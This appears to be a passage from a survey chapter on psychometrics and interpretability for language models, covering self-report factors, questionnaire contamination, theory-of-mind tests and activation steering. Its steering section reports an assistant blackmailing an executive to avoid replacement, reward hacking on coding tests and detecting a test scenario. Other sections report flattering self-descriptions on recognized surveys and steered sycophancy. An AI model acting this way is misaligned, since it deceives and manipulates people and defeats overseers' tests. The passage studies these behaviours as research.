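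The model judges also agreed with the self-reports on responsiveness far more than people did (0.53 against 0.18). The difference was just significant in a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and it persisted when Contreras controlled for response length and formatting. Model judges and the models they rate may share a standard for how a good assistant sounds. If so, a researcher who used only model judges to check the self-reports would have mistaken this shared standard for evidence of a trait.

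### Value systems from models' own words

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five partly through the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between individuals that matter most to them. Researchers collected trait adjectives, had people rate themselves or others on them, and used factor analysis to find the dimensions. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* repeats this kind of study with characters played by GPT-4. Because it uses human trait adjectives, it tests whether the model can reproduce the human trait structure, not whether models have their own.

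Other researchers have had models supply the words. In 2024, Pablo Biedma and others elicited value words from more than 30 language models. They combined factor analysis with grouping by meaning and arrived at three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. In 2025, Haoran Ye and others extracted values from text that models had written and derived a five-factor system. They reported that this system predicted models' safety better than a standard theory of human values did.

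Even when models generate the words themselves, those words come from human language. "Honest" and "trustworthy" are closely associated in almost any English text, so a dimension that contains both may reflect only how people use the words rather than how models behave. Evidence that the dimensions predict safety is more useful than evidence that they are orderly, because it links them to something other than word use. However, a general tendency to give approved answers could affect both the value scores and some safety tests.

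### Models as a sample

Factor analysis usually needs hundreds of independent respondents, but Contreras had 25 models respond to 240 statements. With so few respondents, some statements will correlate by chance and form spurious factors. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, most of which Contreras judged to be small artifacts of the method. Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, so the number depends partly on judgment.

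The close match between the first and last 15 runs shows that the factors don't depend on random variation between runs. It doesn't remove this concern, though, because both halves contain the same 25 models, and another 25 might yield different factors. When Contreras tested the five-factor scheme on the second half of the runs, the comparative fit index was only 0.53, about as low as the value that Sühr and colleagues counted as a failure when they fitted the Big Five to GPT-4's personas. Contreras argues that poor fit is typical of broad personality scales and relies instead on the repeated appearance of the factors.

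The effective sample is smaller still because some of the models are related. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano come from one developer and probably share much of their training, yet they count as three separate respondents. OpenAI and Anthropic together made 32 of the 78 models for which Zhao and colleagues report factor scores, so a factor in such data might describe the house styles of a few companies. Contreras checked for this by repeating the analysis without each developer in turn. The factors mostly survived, but without OpenAI's four models the congruence of the verbosity factor, on which self-reports had seemed to predict behaviour, fell to 0.61. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check by leaving out types of task, but not developers.

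The list of scores also appears to include the same model under two names, Claude Opus 4.5 with and without its release date. One entry scores 2.38 on absolutist and the other −0.66, a difference of three standard deviations. The planful scores are closer, at −0.69 and −0.03. If both entries are the same model, the correction for tasks and harnesses was incomplete, and the absolutist score partly reflects the circumstances in which people ran the model.

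Models also differ in ways that have no human counterpart, such as their number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how this affects measures of capability, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72 per cent of the variation shared across tasks. An earlier study of 591 models had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns found that the number of parameters predicted 47 per cent of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor, and concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size.

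Kearns therefore proposed a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. The statistical model also transforms the scores, because accuracy tends to rise along an S-shaped curve as language models grow. With these changes, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns associates the first with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning steps and sensitivity to meaning, and the third with keeping track of many changes.

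But Kearns also fitted a version that transformed the scores without allowing for size, and it produced almost the same result, with factors explaining 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the transformation, not the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still correlated with size. Kearns shows that a general factor can depend on how the scores are scaled, but the evidence that the factor merely reflected size is weaker.

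Kearns then tested the capabilities on each of the 19 tasks in turn, after estimating them from the other 18. Kearns used the weaker 80 per cent of results on the remaining task to work out how performance depended on the capabilities, then predicted the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), so the new capabilities may predict no better than the old ones.

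A similar test for traits would estimate a model's planfulness from some tasks and use it to predict how the model handles an interruption or a change of instructions in another. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than one based on the model's age, size and developer. In Zhao and colleagues' data, five of the six factors correlate with release date, so some of what looks like character may reflect changes in training methods.

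The population of models changes too quickly for any set of factors to be permanent. The Claude models from version 4.0 to 4.5 mostly score high on the energetic factor, while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 score one standard deviation or more below average. A factor analysis of only the newest models might not find an energetic factor. Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in their own tests, which would make the available models a selected group.

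## Tests with unfamiliar items and indirect tasks

A description of a model, whether it comes from human psychology or from models' own behaviour, should hold for questions that were not in the model's training data. Such questions are hard to find because developers rarely publish their training data, and most of the tests researchers use have been online for years, often with the scoring key and papers on how people tend to answer.

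Suppose 95 per cent of models with some ability pass a test, and 90 per cent of models without it also pass because they have seen the answers. A pass is then almost no evidence for the ability. If the same test were given to models that had not seen the answers, and only 10 per cent of those without the ability passed, a pass would be 9.5 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it.

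### What models know about published questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *The Personality Illusion*) tested how well 21 models know four inventories on personality, dark traits, values and moral judgment. Given only an inventory's name and an item's number, the models wrote sentences that were on average no closer to the real item than a plain definition of the trait was (similarity 0.31 against 0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56, so it probably remembers some of the wording.

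The models were much more accurate about how items are scored. They matched items to traits with an average F1 score of 0.94 (F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken matches, and guessing among five traits gives 0.2). When the researchers asked for an answer that would earn a particular score, GPT-5 was off by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

The paper counts all this as contamination, but the results don't prove that the models had read the tests, because the wording of most items reveals the trait being measured. Whether a model had read a test or inferred the trait from the wording hardly affects what its score means, since either kind of knowledge lets it produce any profile, including a flattering one.

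Models seem to describe themselves more flatteringly when they can recognise a personality test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) presented 100 Big Five items in batches of 1 to 20, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random items more than 90 per cent of the time. As the batches grew from 1 item to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

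Larger batches also let a model match its later answers to its earlier ones, which could exaggerate any profile. But when the prompt announced a Big Five survey, a single item had about the same effect as a batch of five, so recognizing the survey seems to be enough to shift the answers. Paraphrasing the items barely changed the size of the shift. Using only reverse-keyed items roughly halved it, so a habit of agreeing can't fully explain it.

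The experiment doesn't show which answers are closer to the truth. Four of GPT-4's five single-item scores were within a third of a point of the scale's midpoint, and a model that declined to describe itself would also score near the midpoint.

Later work is consistent with this result, though it doesn't repeat the experiment on newer models. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. *The Personality Trap* warns that the shift is a particular problem for inventories that include their own scales for socially desirable answering. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-5 matched practically every item to its trait, so newer models have at least the knowledge such a shift requires.

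### What makes an item new

A test item can have new wording and still be familiar in every other respect. The table shows four ways to make a test of caution less familiar.

| What is new | Example | What a cautious response then excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I weigh what I say" in place of "Choose my words with care" | Recall of the exact sentence |
| Surface story | A question about eating a wild mushroom in place of one about signing a contract | Recall of a particular scenario |
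| Format | Advice to a friend who wants to lend out his savings, in place of a rating from 1 to 5 | A habit tied to rating scales |
| Purpose of the task | A request to tidy a folder in which one file has no backup | Recognition of a question about caution |

The folder task tests caution indirectly, because caution affects what the model should do but nobody mentions it. Researchers also use indirect questions to check facts they have implanted in models, which a later section covers. A new story is a weaker test than it appears, because a model may recognize the plot.

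### Altered stories about false beliefs

The best-documented example concerns theory of mind, which is an ability rather than a trait. It means keeping track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it with false-belief stories, in which a character believes something the child hearing the story knows is wrong. Children begin to answer correctly at about age four.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models could solve false-belief stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories to guard against memorization, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. The new stories still used classic plots.

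Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the plots of Kosinski's stories so that the right answers changed, but GPT-3.5 mostly still gave the original answers. In one of the original stories, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see into it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99 per cent probability that she believes it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and John returns. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket.

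| Story | Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is inside | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
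| Cat | The question is what Mark, who moved the cat, believes | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with knowing 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the procedure. Ullman also rejects both options in Kosinski's dilemma, that either the models have theory of mind or psychologists must re-examine their tests. A test can be valid for people and still be poor evidence about a machine, because we also consider how the test-taker is likely to reach its answers. Block used the same reasoning about his conversation machine.

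GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 97.5 per cent to zero on one kind of story, when an object lay on a box instead of in it. Lin (2026) cites these results, by Natalie Shapira and others, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

### Why a failure can mislead

Altering a test item can also add new difficulties. Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 failed a further question about the transparent bag, which asked what Sam loves eating. The error depended on a double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured the right answer, popcorn, at 58 per cent.

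Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong. They used 14 stories in which a woman finds a transparent container with a misleading label and is delighted. The model has to choose which of two foods she loves, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. They then spelled out one inference at a time, with 20 answers per story.

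| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | Not tested | 27% |

Explaining transparency didn't help, but stating that the woman recognizes the contents raised GPT-4's performance to about its level on Kosinski's unaltered stories. The last two rows suggest that simply lengthening the sentence or mentioning her mental state would not have helped as much. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks into a see-through container knows what it holds.

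This narrows the failure, but it is still a failure of theory of mind. Young children understand that seeing leads to knowing, and with the added sentence the model doesn't have to make that inference. GPT-4 could apparently reason from what a character knows to what she wants, but had trouble working out what she knows.

Errors on longer tests are similarly ambiguous. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models often pass short false-belief stories but score below people on tests with more characters and events. Scores rose substantially when a separate procedure parsed the story and tracked its events. Some of the errors therefore came from losing track of the story, and only those that remain after such help are good evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs.

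### How newer models do

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave altered stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. Because Ullman's stories were public, the researchers wrote two new ones for each of seven alterations. Claude solved all ten stories for five of the alterations, and the other models earned 8.5 to 9 points out of 10. Claude without its reasoning mode earned 7.

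Nearly every model did badly on the other two alterations, which changed the story of the moved object. When the containers were transparent, only GPT-5 scored at least half marks. When the object lay on the containers instead of in them, every model scored zero. In one such story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

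De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to see that the flower is in plain view. But the models handled a transparent container in the story about a label, so it is at least as plausible that they recognized a famous plot. The intended answer is also debatable, since Adu might walk to the chest before looking around. People's answers to the same stories would show how obvious the intended answer is. The scores are also rough, because there are two stories per alteration.

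A larger benchmark that de Haan and colleagues reanalysed provides better evidence that models rely on the plot. The character is mistaken in some of its stories and right in others.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that assumes every character is mistaken will answer all the false-belief questions correctly. True-belief stories expose this habit, just as reverse-keyed items expose respondents who get full marks on forward-keyed items by always agreeing. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini would have scored nearly perfectly on an evaluation with only classic false-belief stories.

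*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models on indirect tasks, in which they had to plan and act to bring about a belief in someone else. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. GPT-5 probably did not succeed by recalling a well-known answer, because the task required a plan. So at least some models from 2025 can use theory of mind in unfamiliar settings, though models of the same generation still make mistakes when a detail of a familiar plot is changed.

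### Predicting behaviour from an inferred belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test generalization by asking whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do next. This test does not rely on a correct answer.

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

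They then assumed that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a decision, the assumption is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, with β above 0

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers α and β describe how a model turns belief into action. With invented values of α = 2.2 and β = 2, a model orders the kidney test 10 per cent of the time when its belief is 0.10, half the time at 0.25 and 90 per cent of the time at 0.50. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode almost any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean little.

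After fitting these values on some cases, the researchers inferred z for new cases from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions. They then did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers to the probability questions. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

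Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A prompt might say to act above a probability of one third, or that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points if the event occurs and loses one otherwise. All three imply the same threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet, while the strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, treated the versions almost alike. For the best models, predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two of these formats, or two of the three areas, and tested it on the remaining one.

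The belief a model states depends partly on the run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several answers after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the passages.

The paper concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting the behavior of capable models. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that models have beliefs in a fuller sense, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models do. They also leave open whether a belief requires a particular internal state, and they tested only single decisions, not long tasks. An interpretationist would need little more evidence than they provide. Someone who thinks a belief must be stored could object that every prompt repeats the same evidence, so a model might just be weighing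 it anew in the same way each time.

For traits, α and β may matter more than z. A belief concerns one patient, but the threshold at which a model orders a test carries over from patient to patient. A model that orders the test at a 10 per cent chance of disease is more cautious about missed disease than one that waits for 40 per cent, and the question can show this without mentioning caution. If models with low thresholds in medicine also had low thresholds in other areas where missing a problem does serious harm, that would be evidence of a trait.

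### Training with one inventory and testing with another

*FATE-5* used new items to check whether training had given a model a personality or only taught it to fill in a questionnaire. A small network turned a target profile, five scores from 0 to 100, into 64 vectors that precede the conversation and act as a prompt. It was trained on dialogues and two inventories, the Big Five Inventory and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. The questionnaire answers came from the scoring key, so a target of 80 on extraversion meant answering 4 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones. A later stage adjusted a small set of added parameters to make the dialogue more natural.

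They tested the result on two inventories that were not used in training, the Ten Item Personality Inventory and the BFI-2, with the items worded conversationally. In three models, recovered scores correlated 0.97 to 0.99 with the targets. The typical error was 9 to 12 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 29 for always choosing the midpoint. Because the BFI-2 is a revision of one of the training inventories, this shows transfer to closely related questions, not to a new kind of test.

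Dialogue is a more indirect test. Two simulated speakers with different random profiles talked for ten turns, and judges picked the one with more of a given trait. In the version built on Llama 3 8B, people chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They also scored 79 per cent when the researchers steered the same model's activations instead, although the steered model's questionnaire error was about what always choosing the midpoint would give. A trait can therefore be clear to people judging a dialogue even when it does not show up on a questionnaire.

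The comparison of questionnaire scores gives FATE-5 an advantage, since no rival method had trained on questionnaires. A more informative test left out FATE-5's questionnaire training. Accuracy in dialogue, as judged by other language models, then fell from 75 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Learning to answer items consistently had therefore helped the model to talk in character, though only one model was tested.

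Memorized answers can't explain these results, because the training examples contained neither the dialogues nor the items of the test inventories. But the personality is a role by design. Removing the vectors and added parameters restores the original model, and a different set of five numbers produces a different character. A model that has learned how careful people talk and act can apply that knowledge to new cases involving a form, a friend's savings or an unprotected file. Passing tests with new material is strong evidence against recall, but it doesn't distinguish a well-learned role from a lasting disposition.

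## Changing a model's internal activity to test causes

Asking a model new questions can't distinguish a well-learned role from a lasting disposition, so researchers also test the computation that produces its answers. They look for a direction in the model's activations that correlates with caution, strengthen or weaken it, and check whether the model behaves more or less cautiously.

### Finding a direction and adding it

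To find a direction for caution, researchers run the model on cautious and rash texts, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average over cautious texts − average over rash texts

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (4, 1, 2) for the cautious texts and (1, 1, 6) for the rash texts. Subtracting the rash average from the cautious average gives the direction (3, 0, −4). Its second number is 0 because the two averages have the same second number.

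A simple probe scores a new text by how far its activations lie along the direction:

score = (h · v) / |v|

Here h is the text's activations and v is the direction. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products, and |v| is the direction's length, which is 5 in this example. Cautious texts score 0.8 on average and rash ones −4.2. A new text with activations (3, 7, 3) scores −0.6, so a probe with its cutoff halfway between the averages, at −1.7, would label it cautious. Many researchers instead train the probe on labelled examples to find the weighting that best separates the groups.

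Steering changes the activations themselves:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

At strength 1, the average rash text moves from (1, 1, 6) to (4, 1, 2), exactly where the average cautious text lies.

Subtraction removes only what the two groups share. If the cautious texts are also longer or more formal, the direction will partly represent length or formality. Researchers therefore try to write pairs of texts that differ in little besides the trait.

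### Why reading is weaker than intervening

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses (see the first section), or by detecting something other than the intended trait. Michael Keeman points out in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotion in models' activations used texts that name the emotion, such as "I was devastated", so their probes might have learned only to recognize the word.

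Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 scenes without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photograph beside a small urn. In six models, probes separated such scenes almost perfectly from neutral ones. The probes were only 1 to 7 per cent less accurate at telling eight emotions apart in these scenes than in texts that contained emotion words. They were evidently responding to more than vocabulary.

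Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of scenes without them. This helped the model name the scene's own emotion, whichever emotion the source text expressed. The copied activations apparently carried a general signal that something emotional was happening. If they had carried a particular emotion, those from a text about rage should have pushed the model towards answering "rage". The probes alone could not have revealed this, because they could identify all eight emotions.

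Strong steering can push activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, where the model's behaviour may be weak evidence of how it usually works. Even when adding a direction makes a model more cautious, the model's ordinary caution may come from something else. Researchers can partly address this second problem by also subtracting the direction and checking whether the model's ordinary caution declines.

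Steering experiments also need controls for other explanations:

| Control | What researchers do | Rival explanation for extra caution |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Add an unrelated vector of the same length | Any disturbance makes the model hesitate |
| General ability | Give the steered model arithmetic problems, or count how many of its answers make sense | The model is confused and refuses because it can't do the task |
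| Unrelated traits | Measure politeness and sociability as well | The direction stands for something broader, such as formality |
| Unseen prompts | Test situations that played no part in finding the direction | The direction carries peculiarities of the original texts |

Random directions are a fairly easy control to pass. In a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A random direction is therefore almost unrelated to caution, but it may also be unrelated to anything else the model uses. A direction from a different contrast, such as formal versus informal texts, is a stricter control.

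### Persona vectors and emotion vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, applied the method to character traits. According to Keeman's summary, Chen's group found directions for traits including sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, and the directions predicted and tracked changes in a model's personality after further training. Ma and colleagues report that the group also used the directions to filter out training data that would induce an unwanted trait. The link with training is useful evidence because training can change a trait without anyone adding the direction by hand. If a model flatters more after its activations move along the sycophancy direction during training, the direction is connected with sycophancy that the researchers didn't produce by adding it.

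Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. Emotions are passing states rather than traits, but the researchers tested whether the directions affect behaviour that people describe with trait words, including sycophancy.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of more than 200,000. The instructions prohibited the word and its direct synonyms. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, so that features of ordinary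 conversation would not affect the result.

The resulting vectors were most active on passages about the corresponding emotion in documents that weren't used to find them. They also responded to differences in meaning between nearly identical texts. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000. As the model worked, the "surprised" vector became more active when a user mentioned an attachment that didn't exist, and the "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted how much of its token allotment it had used.

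The vectors were also arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Their main axis of variation correlated 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because they expect much simpler programs for representing words to show a similar arrangement. The arrangement is good evidence that the model has learned how people write about emotions, but it provides little evidence about the model's own reactions.

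### What steering changed

To test the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" vector was more active on activities the model preferred (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was more active on those it avoided (−0.74).

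They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been an even match for another would win about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, the size and sign of the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (the two correlated at 0.85), so here the intervention supported the earlier correlational result. But the added vectors were half as long as the model's typical activations, which is a large change, and the model was choosing between descriptions of activities, not acting.

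The next tests measured something closer to behaviour and needed much smaller changes to the model's activations. In one, the model acts as Alex, an email assistant at an invented company, and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The other measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's tests without doing what the task asks. The model has to sum lists of numbers faster than any legitimate program can, but the test lists follow a regular pattern that allows a shortcut. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or used the shortcut when a vector 5 per cent as long as typical activations was added or subtracted.

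| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70 per cent with it strongly added. Because subtraction reduced both behaviours below their ordinary rates, the vector probably contributes to them even without steering. But subtracting it may push the model towards an opposite state instead of just removing the original one.

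Other vectors served as controls. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither steering in itself nor a negative mood explains the increase. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a low strength and then fell, because the strongly steered model revealed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate would have wrongly concluded that strong anger made the model behave better.

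The wording of the answers did not always reveal the change. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote outbursts in capitals while it cheated, but with "desperate" added, it could cheat just as often in composed, methodical prose. A direction for caution might only add "perhaps" to a model's sentences, as an earlier section noted. Here the "desperate" direction changed a choice without changing the tone, which is much better evidence of a causal role in behaviour.

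The blackmail result applies to an early version of the model in an invented scenario. The researchers used that version because the final one readily recognized the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary, describes such behaviour as rare in the released model.

In the tests of sycophancy, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. Adding "loving" made it call the paintings a gift, and subtracting "loving" made it reject the claim more bluntly. Several vectors affect sycophancy, and each also affects something else. A later section discusses whether a trait should have a single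 internal representation.

### The same trait across situations

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied personality traits more directly in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They drew on the psychologist David Funder's view that persons, situations and behaviours have to be understood together. In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, they treated an internal representation as the person, a scenario that calls for a response as the situation, and performance on a wider range of social tasks as the behaviour.

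The researchers found directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature is a direction. For each Big Five trait, they used 500 pairs of reactions, each pair containing one high-trait and one low-trait reaction to the same situation. They kept features that were active on many more reactions of one kind than of the other, then steered the model with each one to see whether its answers changed as the trait would predict.

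The feature chosen for conscientiousness was active on 347 of the 500 highly conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After the researchers reworded all the reactions, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature depended more on wording. Its count fell from 322 to 252 on the highly neurotic reactions and rose from 48 to 101 on the opposite ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on situations they had not used in the search. In each, a user describes a problem, and the model gives advice and picks an option. The trait score is the share of valid answers in which the model picks an option high in the trait. They also counted how many answers were coherent and followed the instructions.

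| Trait | Score without steering | Feature added | Feature subtracted | Lowest share of valid answers when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 94% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 96% |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 94% |
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 95% |

The researchers count all five traits as successes because every score moved in the right order. The effects on extraversion and neuroticism are clear, but the openness score moved by less than 0.03 between the two extremes. Whether a shift that small means anything depends on how far an arbitrary feature would move the score.

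Counting valid answers was useful for comparing sparse features with ordinary directions, which are made by subtracting averages. Adding the ordinary direction for neuroticism raised the score to 0.93, apparently the strongest result in the study, but only 14 per cent of the answers were valid. For extraversion, the ordinary direction lowered the score whether the researchers added or subtracted it, which suggests that it disturbed the model more than it controlled the trait. For agreeableness, however, the ordinary direction worked better than the sparse features, moving the score further both up and down (0.81 and 0.42) while about 99 per cent of the answers remained valid.

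In the third part of the study, the same features changed performance on social tasks. Adding the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but worsened the handling of details. The neuroticism feature weakened rule-following and improved creative skill. Zhang and colleagues say these trade-offs match research on people. The match would be persuasive if they had predicted the gains and losses beforehand, because the Big Five literature is large enough to contain precedents for many different patterns.

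### Scoring a trait from activations

Ma and colleagues use a direction to measure a trait instead of changing it. As an earlier section explained, they prompt a model to show a trait and to avoid it, and locate its neutral activations between the two. The share of the way from avoiding to showing is

share = ((neutral − avoiding) · (showing − avoiding)) / |showing − avoiding|²

In the three-number example, let the average for avoiding caution be (1, 1, 6), the average for showing it (4, 1, 2) and the neutral average (3, 7, 3). The share is then 18/25, or 72 per cent. But the neutral average is further from both of the others than they are from each other, because its second number is 7 and theirs is 1, a difference the formula ignores. Ma and colleagues concede that neutral behaviour may not lie near the line between the two prompted extremes, and that the method would then be poorly calibrated.

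Across ten rewordings of the prompts, the activation method's neuroticism scores for Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of 1.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.9 and 10.4 for two questionnaires. But the average scores differed between methods. The activation method gave 32, the questionnaires gave 31 and 43, and another model that judged free answers gave 12. Ma and colleagues don't show which is right, because they tested how much the scores changed under rewording, not whether they predicted the model's behavior. The activation method also still depends on role-play, since both ends of its scale are performances that the prompt requested and a judge model scored.

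### Whose trait a direction represents

A language model learns to represent many characters, so a direction for anxiety in its internal activity may represent the anxiety of whoever the text is about. If so, steering with that direction might make the model write an anxious character without revealing any anxiety of the model's own.

The emotion study provides direct evidence for this. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector rose when the model read the executive's message begging a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when the model, as Alex, planned the blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues also had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had independently assigned emotions. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's. Both sets worked whether the human or the assistant was speaking.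 The directions hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

They also looked for a direction that represents a character's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the character is hiding it or talking about something else. A probe trained to find one distinguished 15 emotions with 39 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 7 per cent for guessing, on dialogues like those used in training. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The vectors that did work were local, tracking whichever emotion mattered for the next words.

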